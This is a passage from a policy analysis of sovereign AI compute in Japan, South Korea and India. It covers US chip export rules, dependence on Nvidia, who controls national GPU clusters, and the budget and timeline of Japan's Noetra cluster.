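*VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand how people speak, rather than whether they know facts about India, by asking what a sentence means in context in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.86 on the multiple-choice questions, while Sarvam's much larger 105-billion-parameter model scored 0.77. The gap was wider in translation quality, where Gemma scored 0.81 and Sarvam's model 0.66. The same Sarvam model is also about 15 points behind the best US model on graduate-level science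 questions, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

So the reply that foreign models now handle these languages well is mostly right for written text in the larger Indian languages. Speech and rare dialects could be different, and Sahdev's recordings would help most there. Japanese and Korean developers probably have an even harder task, because the web holds so much text in both languages that US labs should be able to do well in them.

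This weakens the case for training national-language models from scratch but helps the case for inference. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a single H100. An Indian hospital could use it on an Indian server, keep its patients' records in the country and adapt the model with its own data. Public money would then go towards running and adapting models, and India would still need many GPUs.

### How firmly the purposes bind

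A cluster's stated purpose doesn't physically limit what it can do. If Noetra's chips can train a large model for robots, they can train a language model too. *Dream factory* (Park, 2026) reports that the platform SK Telecom has chosen for its planned AI cloud supports both training and running very large models.

Official purposes can also change quickly. Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and a second less than seven months later, largely because AI agents had advanced so fast. The Cabinet Office now wants Japan to get better at pretraining as well as at adapting finished models. Noetra's site is due to open in June 2028, according to IDC (2026). At the current pace, the government could rewrite the plan two or three times before the chips are running.

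Indian developers' ambitions are already growing beyond the Economic Survey's small models. In August 2026 Sarvam planned to release a trillion-parameter model within six months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, expected it to be globally competitive, though the same article notes that it would still be smaller than the top US and Chinese models. Mohapatra argued for it on the grounds that India needs models built and served locally at lower prices, so it seems intended to serve the present purpose on a larger scale.

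Some of the bolder official claims also look more modest in context. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said in June that India "won't be second to anybody" (The Pioneer, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). He was launching a video model with 14 billion parameters, which its developer was promoting for its low price.

The practical limits come from funding and existing users. FRONTia's first funding comes from bonds for Japan's green transition, and the project faces an annual review, so officials would have to justify a switch to general language models. Hyundai would have to delay its self-driving work to lend out its GPUs. These limits will tighten if the programmes succeed, because a cluster serving millions of people every day is much harder to clear for a six-month training run than an idle one.

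## The view that hosting a frontier run would not mean controlling it

Suppose OpenAI rented a large site in South Korea and trained its next frontier model there. OpenAI would own the model, even though the land, the electricity and perhaps the building were Korean. A five-terabyte file takes about seven minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit line, so OpenAI could move the finished weights to Texas the same afternoon. South Korea would gain rent, taxes and some skilled jobs, but it would have no more say over who could use the model than if OpenAI had trained it in Abilene, Texas.

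That lack of say mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026), an inquiry by the news site Breeze in Busan, reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order later that month, but Mythos 5 at first returned only for approved US organisations. Because the order concerned who could use the models, moving the servers to Seoul would not have helped Korean users.

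A run by a domestic team on a domestic cluster is a better test of the sceptical view, because a company in the country would then hold the weights and the US government couldn't easily withdraw them. Sceptics can still point out that the team would need Nvidia's equipment for that run and later ones, that the US government decides where Nvidia may sell, and that the team's own government may have no right to the chips.

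### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies much of a cluster besides the GPUs. Inside a rack, the chips exchange data over its NVLink connections, and between racks they often use its InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment. Engineers build their training software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and one of its libraries handles the step in which thousands of GPUs combine their corrections. Most of the code that describes a model will run on other companies' chips, but the code that makes 10,000 chips work together quickly is much harder to adapt.

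A frontier run can be done without Nvidia chips. Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Google's. But these chips are also American, so a country that switched to them would still be subject to US export rules. Huawei's Ascend chips would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break US export rules.

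The market research firm IDC places Japan's arrangement between full independence and outright subordination. Nvidia holds the computing technology. The 44 companies behind Noetra hold modest stakes and supply data from their factories and other workplaces, and Japan means to own that data and the models trained on it. IDC adds that using Nvidia's technology could deepen Japan's dependence on the company. In an early sign of this, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed in July to building on Nvidia's open robot models, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T. Noetra's future model will therefore have to win over Japanese robot makers that have already started with models from Nvidia, its own supplier.

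IDC's description seems fair for a robotics project, where factory data could matter more than the newest chips. It would be less reassuring for a frontier run, because owning good data doesn't help a country obtain the next 100,000 GPUs.

### The US export rules since November 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Allies, including Japan and South Korea, could buy unlimited numbers of chips. India was in the middle tier, where each country had a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027, although there were ways to obtain more. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

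The replacement took a long time. A draft from early 2026 would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that for exports of 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have had to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees, and that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. A purchase large enough for a run like Astra's would have fallen in that range. The administration withdrew the draft in March.

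The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally abolishes the diffusion rule and requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for smuggling to China. It also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and Russia, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Japan, South Korea and India are in none of these groups.

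So Nvidia needs no licence to supply most customers in the three countries. India has gained the most from the change because it now has the same access as Japan and South Korea. The main exceptions are Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world and data centres that Nvidia knows will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold for a large amount is about 760 H100s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation.

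This access could disappear quickly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, without a vote in Congress. The November rule took effect the day it was published, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new licence requirements or import restrictions.

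The licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. If the US government added South Korea on the same terms, Microsoft could keep bringing GPUs into a data centre near Seoul while Naver waited for a licence. The country's total computing capacity might keep growing, but foreign companies would own more of it. There is no sign that the US government plans this for Japan, South Korea or India.

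### New shipments and chips already installed

Washington can exert control most simply by stopping new shipments. It has less power over installed chips, but the November rule extends that power. Before the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, US export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company over the internet, a position that dated back to official advice from 2009. Now the owner of a Japanese or Indian cluster who begins renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies needs a US licence, even if the chips arrived years ago and the owner had no part in the original sale.

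Kim wrote in July that, under the export rules, a lawfully bought chip in a South Korean data centre may keep running, while future deliveries, technical support and software updates depend on decisions in Washington. That is still right, but the US government now also claims authority over some changes in how the chip is used. Kim also dates the end of the diffusion rule to May 2025, but according to the November rule, that was an announcement, which the new rule formalises.

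The November rule would not stop Naver from training a Korean model on its own GPUs. But it works by requiring a licence to put an installed chip to certain new uses, and a future administration could extend that requirement to others, such as very large training runs. The usual penalties would apply, such as blocking the owner's future purchases or adding the company to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. A company that needed another generation of GPUs would find these penalties hard to ignore.

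Nvidia is also beginning to track its chips after selling them. On 30 November it said that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The operators will have to use it to prove where their GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), and Nvidia will also send inspectors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia gave no start date, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*), which is enough to tell Seoul from Shanghai but not to identify a building.

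Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The June text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry a mechanism showing whether someone has diverted them. Leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill was not yet law at that point.

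No public evidence shows that Washington or Nvidia can disable a GPU remotely today, which is a separate capability from tracking one. Nvidia says it doesn't want kill switches in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill of that name forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them.

The reply that installed chips keep working is largely correct, and Meta's Llama 3 run gives a rough idea of how long they would last. In 54 days, faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted the run about 200 times. With roughly 16,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 8 per cent failing each year, and many of those would have worked again after a reset. A country that lost all supplies and support could probably keep a large cluster useful for several years by taking parts from broken servers, though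 the lack of security updates would be a growing problem.

That would be long enough to finish a run and then serve the model to users. It would not keep the country at the frontier for long, because the largest runs keep growing. An embargo would therefore threaten a country's next frontier model far more than its existing one.

### Who could direct the chips to one run

Even with secure supplies, a frontier run requires somebody to clear the machines of other work for months. South Korea is the best-documented case, thanks to Kim's inquiry. The government first wanted public institutions to hold 51 per cent of the company that would build the National AI Computing Center. Two tenders failed to produce a viable bidder, because private investors would have carried most of the risk as minority shareholders. Under the agreements signed in May 2026, Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company,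 holds 30 per cent, public institutions 29 per cent and other private companies 41 per cent. The centre is still being planned and should hold 15,000 AI chips by 2028.

Under South Korean company law, the most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a shareholder needs more than a third to be sure of blocking them. The public side's 29 per cent stake is just short of that. It may have a veto by contract, but the full terms have not been published, and neither has the share of capacity that the centre must keep for public users when paying customers want it.

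The government has a stronger claim to the GPUs it pays for directly. Kim's figures, taken from the science ministry's procurement announcements, are for chips ordered, which may not yet be running:

| Procurement | GPUs ordered | For government use | Kept by cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |
| 2026 | 9,704 | 6,376 | 3,328 |

The ministry can decide which projects receive the 16,832 chips in the government's share, but five cloud companies have contracts to house and run them. Those companies manage the user accounts, the storage and the software that schedules jobs. Kim points out that a ministry could have the contractual right to take over a system and still be unable to use it, because the engineers who understand it work for the operator. Even if all 16,832 chips were on one network, they would be about a sixth of the number that trained Astra.

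Most of the 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia promised to South Korea are due to belong to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, so to use them the government would have to rent them or persuade the owners to cooperate. Emergency laws that let governments requisition private property are meant for wars and disasters. Using one to take GPUs for a training run would invite a court case and make future investors more cautious.

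Japan's government has the most direct control over AIST's cluster, because AIST is a public institute. It has previously set aside part of the cluster for weeks at a time so one team could train a language model. Noetra should also be able to concentrate its planned site on a single model, since that is the company's purpose, and the economy ministry can use its annual review to cut funding. But IDC warns that each of the 44 companies may want the model to suit its own products, which could make the result "optimal for no one". They could agree on one large run and still spend months arguing over what the model should learn. SoftBank decides how to use its own clusters, subject to its contracts with customers.

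India's government has the least control of the three. It chooses who receives a rent subsidy, while private companies own the GPUs and sign the contracts. Officials could award one developer an unusually large allocation, but they would still have to combine chips from several owners and sites. The government has even less control over the foreign-owned sites being built in India, because most of their capacity is meant for the owners or their customers.

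In all three countries, the person best placed to order a very large domestic run is probably the head of a company such as Naver or SoftBank, who could commit the company's own chips without asking a minister. A US lab with a long lease would have similar control over the site it rented. The government could regulate the site or even cut off its electricity, but it could not make the lab train a national model.

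A state that controls the chips also doesn't necessarily control the resulting model. Kim shows that South Korea's national model project provides public computing, but the companies choose the licences. Anyone may modify and redistribute SK Telecom's A.X K1, while a business that wants to sell an adapted version of LG's K-EXAONE to a hospital needs a separate agreement with LG. Kim suggests that the state should at least obtain a permanent licence for defined government uses in return for its support. This safeguard would cost little and be much easier to negotiate before a run than after it.

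### Memory chips as bargaining power

The strongest reply is that Nvidia depends on South Korea too. In 2025 SK Hynix and Samsung together made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the US company Micron made nearly all the rest. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can't work without this memory, and new memory plants take years to build. If South Korean supplies stopped, Nvidia would have to cut production sharply.

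But a threat to stop them would be hard to believe, because SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their most profitable business and South Korea would delay the GPUs it was waiting for. The decision would also rest first with the two companies, which have an interest in selling.

Washington can also retaliate. Both companies make memory with US equipment, and since December 2024 US export rules have restricted their sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, even when they make it in South Korea. In 2025 the US government withdrew the standing permission that let both companies bring US tools into their Chinese factories, then replaced it with yearly approvals. The memory business gives Washington a good reason not to put South Korea on the licence list, because both sides would suffer, but it is much less useful to South Korea for demanding extra GPUs.

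Japan has some leverage through companies such as Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for chip factories. The MATCH Act, another bill in the US Congress that is due to join the defence act, would limit the sale and servicing of Tokyo Electron's machines in China and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls, according to Faisal. India has no comparable product to withhold. Its large market and many chip designers may give US companies a reason to lobby on its behalf, but that is weaker protection.

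### Home-made accelerators

South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI designed the AI chips they now sell for inference, and training needs much more memory. Running a 30-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a single 48-gigabyte FuriosaAI RNGD card. Training the same model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 gigabytes, because engineers also have to store corrections to the weights, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the weights. That would fill at least ten cards, before counting the memory needed to process text. The cards would also need fast links to each other and software designed for training.

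An RNGD card is also slower, with roughly a quarter of an H100's peak speed. It performs about 256 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. Matching the 100,000 Blackwells that trained Astra would take about a million cards, even if the network and software were as good as Nvidia's.

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designed its MN-Core processors to handle training for its own deep-learning work, but it trained its PLaMo language models on Nvidia GPUs. The company's head now leads Noetra's joint research, which will use Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the Japanese team with the most experience building an alternative still relies on Nvidia for its largest project. India's IT minister said in early 2025 that the country would have its own GPU in three to five years, which means 2028 at the earliest.

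No developer appears to have trained a large language model from scratch on any of these countries' AI accelerators. Japanese researchers trained Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model released in May 2024, on the Fugaku supercomputer, but its Japanese-designed Fujitsu chips are general-purpose processors. These countries' accelerators are currently suitable at most for training small models or modestly adjusting larger ones. Progress also depends on customers who will tolerate immature software, and South Korea has relaxed its requirement that its computing centre introduce domestic chips. Kim expects the centre to test these chips in a research environment before moving them closer to everyday use.

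US rules also affect chips designed in South Korea. FuriosaAI has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, and Rebellions has its made by Samsung, and both manufacturers rely on US equipment. The November rule makes it harder for designers to have advanced chips made abroad if their country needs a licence for AI chips. If Washington imposed that licence requirement on South Korea, the country could have trouble importing Nvidia's GPUs and getting FuriosaAI's chips made at the same time.

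For now, domestic chips could help most by taking over inference. OpenAI used about half its computing for inference in 2025. A South Korean company with a similar split could free a large share of its Nvidia GPUs for training if RNGD or Rebellions cards could serve its users. The same cards could also keep a hospital's or ministry's model running if GPU deliveries stopped. Kim recommends testing this in advance by moving real workloads onto Korean chips and recording how much code has to change and how much speed is lost.

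## How much compute Japan has in one place, and when

The largest AI cluster in Japan with a firm public chip count belongs to SoftBank, the telecoms company that helps lead Noetra. The cluster has a little over 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, about 4% of the number that OpenAI used to train Astra. The next big increase should come in June 2028, when Noetra plans to open a cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Japan's many other AI chips are split among several owners in different parts of the country.

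### The machines running today

Japanese companies and officials usually give the size of a machine in exaflops. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it measures speed, whereas the FLOP totals for training runs measure work. A chip's speed depends on how precisely it calculates. In its application form for cloud subsidies, the economy ministry tells companies to count the peak speed for 16-bit numbers and to leave out the boost that chips can get from skipping zeros. On that basis, one exaflop is roughly the combined peak speed of a thousand H100s.

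SoftBank built its computing platform in three stages (SoftBank, 2025). It installed over 2,000 Nvidia Ampere GPUs, from the generation before the H100's, in September 2023. It added over 4,000 GPUs of the H100's generation in October 2024 and over 4,000 Blackwells in July 2025. The platform then had more than 10,000 GPUs with a combined 13.7 exaflops, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. The Blackwells provided about 9 of those exaflops.

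The total overstates what a single training run could use. The Blackwells form one cluster on Nvidia's InfiniBand network, but SoftBank doesn't say that one job can span all three generations of chips. Even if one could, the oldest chips would slow down the newest. SoftBank called the Blackwell cluster the world's largest "DGX SuperPOD" with B200s. DGX SuperPOD is Nvidia's ready-made cluster design, so the record excluded clusters that other companies had built to their own designs, the largest of which already had more than 100,000 chips.

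SoftBank's count is more than sixteen months old, and the company may well have added chips since. The machine also already has users. SoftBank gave access first to SB Intuitions, its subsidiary that develops Japanese-language models, and planned to rent capacity to other companies and research institutions.

Japan's main public machine is ABCI 3.0, which AIST opened at Kashiwa, near Tokyo, in January 2025. It has 6,128 H200 GPUs in a single cluster. H200s have more memory than H100s but the same peak speed, so the cluster reaches about 6 exaflops. That is about two-thirds of the computing power of SoftBank's Blackwell cluster, though ABCI 3.0 has more chips. Many research groups and companies share the machine.

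### What the cloud subsidies bought

Most of the other large GPU installations in Japan belong to cloud companies that received public money. In April 2024 METI, the economy ministry, approved subsidies for five projects under an economic security law. It added SoftBank the following month, offering to cover a third of the cost of its supercomputer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs*. The subsidies total at most about ¥115 billion, or roughly $700 million.

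| Company | Maximum subsidy | GPUs and their status |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥50.1 billion | B200s for rent since August 2025 |
| SoftBank | ¥42.1 billion | Over 10,000 GPUs running in July 2025 |
| KDDI | ¥10.2 billion | GB200 system planned for early 2026 |
| Highreso | ¥7.7 billion | H200s for rent since December 2024 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | ¥2.6 billion | No type or number in the approval |
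| GMO Internet | ¥1.9 billion | Additional H200s announced in May 2025 |

These companies had installed about 9.8 exaflops by the end of March 2025, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, a presentation by Yuta Akimoto (2025) of METI's AI industry office. SoftBank's Blackwells, which arrived four months later, would have nearly doubled that total. Akimoto expected it to reach 60 exaflops by March 2028. If all 60 exaflops were running today, they would equal about 6 per cent of the computing power at OpenAI's Abilene site.

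METI's funding rules set a minimum for the total compute a company offers across all its sites, rather than at each site. A company promising capacity by September 2025 needed at least 0.75 exaflops, and one promising it by March 2028 needed 7.5. The higher minimum exceeds the capacity of ABCI 3.0, so the rules favour larger operators. But an operator could still receive funding if it reached 7.5 exaflops with three medium-sized clusters in three cities.

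This suits the programme's purpose of giving a wide range of Japanese developers access to rented GPUs. A start-up that needs 200 chips for two months doesn't need another 5,000 in the same building. In August 2025 KDDI, Sakura and Highreso signed a basic agreement to meet GPU demand together, according to SAKURA internet. Such cooperation can help customers find available chips, but it can't combine them for a large run, because Sakura's main site is in Hokkaido, KDDI's new one is in Osaka and Highreso has one in Kagawa, on the island of Shikoku.

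Some of the individual machines are quite small. Sakura's SAKURAONE, with 800 H100s, ranked 49th in the 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers. KDDI's site at Sakai, in Osaka Prefecture, was due to open by early 2026 with a GB200 NVL72 system, according to Converge Digest. Each NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, so KDDI would need 56 racks to match SoftBank's Blackwell cluster.

Adding ABCI 3.0 and SoftBank's Blackwells to the March 2025 total gives about 25 exaflops for the subsidised and public machines by that summer. This is equivalent to 25,000 H100s, or about 2.5 per cent of Abilene's present computing power. SoftBank had over a third of the 25 exaflops in one cluster.

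### SoftBank's sites in Japan and its plans abroad

SoftBank is adding space for many more chips. In 2025 it agreed to buy much of Sharp's former display factory at Sakai, where it planned to open a data centre of about 150 megawatts in 2026. It is building another at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, which should start at about 50 megawatts and could later exceed 300. SoftBank's published GPU count predates both data centres.

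In an interview that SoftBank (2026) published in February, a manager named Nishizaki said the Tomakomai project was 60 to 70 per cent complete. That estimate included design studies, choosing contractors and talks with officials, so the building itself may have been less advanced. SoftBank aimed to open the site by March 2027.

Abilene's latest expansion uses roughly two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 50 megawatts could run up to 25,000 Blackwells, or fewer after accounting for cooling. Tomakomai could hold a cluster several times larger than any SoftBank has reported, but the company could also divide the building among many customers or fill it gradually as they sign up. The site's power capacity limits how many GPUs it can run, but we need an order or a delivery to know how many it will have.

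SoftBank's largest plans are in the United States. *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan* (Chiang, 2026) reports that SoftBank Group and its telecoms subsidiary said they would set up a US company, SB Neo, in July 2026 to rent out AI computing. It should begin operating between April 2027 and March 2028. The plan is for 10 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity of Noetra's site.

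None of this adds to the compute in Japan. Japanese companies could rent from SB Neo as they rent from any other cloud provider in the United States, but the machines would be under US jurisdiction. SB Neo could slow SoftBank's expansion in Japan, because both would draw on the same management, borrowing capacity and supply of Nvidia chips. But by buying GPUs on that scale, SoftBank should be able to get better prices and earlier deliveries for its Japanese sites. There is no evidence yet of which effect will be stronger.

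### The Noetra cluster

Unlike the subsidised clouds, Noetra's machine would be built to train one family of models. Nvidia announced it in July 2026 with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 CPUs and 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The GPUs will come in racks of 72, and Tom's Hardware calculates in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* that the site needs 382 racks. Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment will connect the racks, so on paper this is a single cluster.

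Its computing power depends on the number format. IDC calculates that the site will be at least 30 times as fast as ABCI 3.0 with 8-bit numbers, which labs increasingly use for much of the arithmetic in training. That would match at least 184,000 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100, according to Nvidia's specifications, so the site would match about 110,000 H100s. On either figure, it would be more than ten times as powerful as SoftBank's Blackwell cluster and have between 44 and 74 per cent of the computing power that trained Astra.

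It would be 3 to 5 per cent of the size planned for Meta's Hyperion, one of the leading sites of 2028.

The 140 megawatts may be enough for Noetra to add racks later. They amount to about 5 kilowatts per GPU, compared with about 2 for the chips that started up at Abilene in November. Rubins use more electricity than Blackwells, and Nvidia's figure may include cooling, which Epoch AI's figure for Abilene leaves out, but these differences don't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. Nvidia also refers to what the site will support "as the AI factory expands".

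### Whether June 2028 is realistic

Noetra plans to begin construction in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Fourteen months is very quick for a new data centre in Japan. According to SoftBank's interview about Tomakomai, a project of that scale usually takes about five years from concept to completion, although this includes planning. Noetra could probably meet its date only by using land that already has a grid connection, and perhaps an existing building.

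Sakai would fit that description. The former Sharp factory there has large buildings and a heavy industrial power supply, and SoftBank plans 150 megawatts at the site, close to what Noetra needs. Neither Noetra nor Nvidia named a site in July, but *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the venture, discusses a computing base at Sakai. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which controls Sharp, as a likely infrastructure partner. Together these details suggest Sakai, but the evidence is weak.

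Noetra says operations will begin in June 2028, but only some of the cluster's 27,500 GPUs may be running then. Large clusters usually start up in stages, and engineers need time to find faulty chips and cables before they can rely on the whole system for a long training run. A cautious estimate is that the full cluster will be ready in the second half of 2028.

By then, the Rubin design will be almost two years old if the racks reach volume production in the second half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware expected. Noetra's engineers would have more mature software and could learn from other companies' mistakes, but a rival spending the same amount in 2028 could probably buy more computing power.

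Until the site opens, Noetra will use computing from providers based in Japan. SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, said SoftBank would supply infrastructure, so its existing clusters are an obvious candidate. Noetra's first reasoning model is due well before the site opens, so it will have to be trained on machines much smaller than the one planned for the site.

### Who pays for the chips

The government's cloud subsidies helped Sakura and SoftBank buy machines for their own businesses. For FRONTia, METI instead gives a grant to NEDO, which commissions Noetra and AIST to do the work. In such an arrangement, the public agency pays for the project itself, including the computing it needs.

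NEDO's basic plan gives two reasons for state funding. The first is that a globally competitive model requires a large number of GPUs, and NEDO doubts that any private company in Japan could afford the initial investment alone. The second is that whether there is a market for a general-purpose Japanese model depends heavily on outside events, such as foreign governments applying their trade controls beyond their borders. If US models stay available, Noetra may have few paying customers. If Washington restricts them, many companies could suddenly need a replacement. Private investors have little reason to fund insurance that mostly benefits other companies, so there is a reasonable case for the state to fund it.

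The plan doesn't settle whether Noetra will buy the GPUs or lease them, or who will have them when the project ends in March 2031. The cluster will have been running for less than three years by then, and whoever controls it could use it for another model, rent it out or sell it.

NEDO has been clearer about who will own the models. Under its call for proposals, the agency will own the intellectual property in the foundation models that Noetra develops, so that companies throughout Japan can use them as shared infrastructure. Japan's usual rule, which lets the contractor keep these rights, still applies to AIST's exploratory research. South Korea's national model project left the question of ownership to its companies.

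### How much of the trillion yen is committed

The firm figure is the ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) in the national budget for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. Bidders in NEDO's call could request up to ¥383.4 billion of this. The rest is presumably for NEDO's administration and studies.

The ¥1 trillion (about $6.1 billion) over five years is much less certain. NEDO asked bidders to propose a total through fiscal 2030 and to treat it as provisional. NEDO also reserved the right to raise or cut the budget, change the work or stop it. IDC goes too far when it says the project commits a trillion yen.

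NEDO's first contract lasts until the end of March 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that funding is subject to annual reviews after the first two years, but NEDO's documents list a review every year from fiscal 2026. A panel of outside experts will assess the models' performance, consider developments elsewhere and decide whether the project should continue. The contract therefore gives Noetra some stability for two years but doesn't guarantee its funding.

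The first contract expires about three months before the cluster is due to open. In both the fiscal 2026 and 2027 reviews, the panel will have to judge models trained on rented machines. If those models disappoint, it will have to decide whether the team is at fault or needs the cluster it was promised. A government that had already paid for tens of thousands of GPUs would be reluctant to leave them idle, and I expect it would change the managers or the goals before it abandoned the cluster.

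The budget for fiscal 2027 will be an earlier test. METI planned to request about ¥7.7 trillion in total for that year, including ¥4.5 trillion under a new uncapped quota for investments such as AI and semiconductors, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*. This suggests that money for AI will be easy to find, though part of the total is spending the ministry would previously have sought in supplementary budgets. The cabinet normally approves the draft budget in late December, and parliament normally votes on it by the end of March, just before Noetra's construction is due to start.

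FRONTia also accounts for 77 per cent of Japan's national AI budget for fiscal 2026. That budget is ¥502.7 billion, up from ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The remaining ¥115.4 billion is less than the whole fiscal 2025 budget, although the 2025 figure included additions to multi-year funds. A large cluster requires this concentration of money, but Japan would have little else of this size to fall back on if Noetra failed.

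### Whether the money is enough

Nobody has disclosed what the site will cost, as The Next Web pointed out when Nvidia announced it. Tom's Hardware estimates that the racks would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, based on quoted prices of $5 million to $7 million each. At $6 million each, the total would be $2.3 billion, almost all of the first year's budget. At $7 million, it would exceed that budget by about $300 million. Noetra also has to pay for engineers, data and rented computing from the same budget.

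Construction and electricity would add to the cost of the racks. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, building a 140-megawatt data centre would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion. Running 140 megawatts continuously uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. At ¥20 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about ¥25 billion a year, or some $400 million in total from the opening until March 2031.

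These rough figures put the cost of the machine that Noetra has announced at between $3.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The full trillion yen would cover that and leave at least $900 million for everything else, but only if the government keeps paying after the first year. The first year's money alone would not be enough unless a partner such as SoftBank supplied the building.

The project's budget leaves little room for a larger cluster. Doubling the number of GPUs at the same prices would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, excluding any extra construction. The government could find that money if it wanted an Astra-sized cluster by 2028, since the sum is small compared with METI's budget request, but it would have to order the GPUs soon and find a site with enough power.

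### Power and the gigawatt plans

Japan's peak electricity demand is around 160 gigawatts, so a 140-megawatt site would add less than a thousandth to it. The difficulty is connecting large new customers to the grid. Akimoto explains that network companies currently extend the grid each time a customer applies, and that some connections take more than ten years. Stalled projects can also delay customers that are ready to use the power.

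METI wants to reverse the order by choosing regions for large groups of data centres and strengthening the grid there in advance. When Akimoto gave the presentation in November 2025, the government was still inviting proposals from local authorities. The plan could help a good deal in the 2030s, but a region chosen in 2026 is unlikely to have major new power lines by June 2028. For the next two or three years, the largest Japanese clusters will probably be built on sites that already have a strong grid connection, such as former factories, or in areas with spare grid capacity, such as parts of Hokkaido and Kyushu.

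The most ambitious foreign-backed plan is in Kyushu. In March 2026 GMI Cloud (2026), a US company that rents out GPUs, announced a $12 billion, one-gigawatt project in Kagoshima that would use the same Rubin racks as Noetra. Kai Shin Digital Infrastructure, a joint venture structured by the investment firm CDIB Capital and Shinetsu Science Industry, started the wider development. Kyushu is a sensible choice because it has nuclear power stations and so much solar power that the grid operator sometimes has to cut solar output.

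GMI's stated budget of $12 billion doesn't match the stated size of one gigawatt. The racks would cost between $14 billion and $19 billion at the density of Noetra's site and the prices Tom's Hardware quotes, excluding buildings and cooling. The $12 billion may cover only a first phase, or GMI may expect customers to pay for some of the chips. Until GMI names its customers and a date for the grid connection, the gigawatt is better treated as an ambition than as future capacity.

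GMI calls the project sovereign AI infrastructure, but a US company would rent out the chips and decide who could use them, subject to its contracts. If an American lab leased the whole site, Japan could host a frontier-scale run several years before it had a domestic cluster capable of one.

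## South Korea's 260,000 Nvidia GPUs: who gets them and how many have arrived

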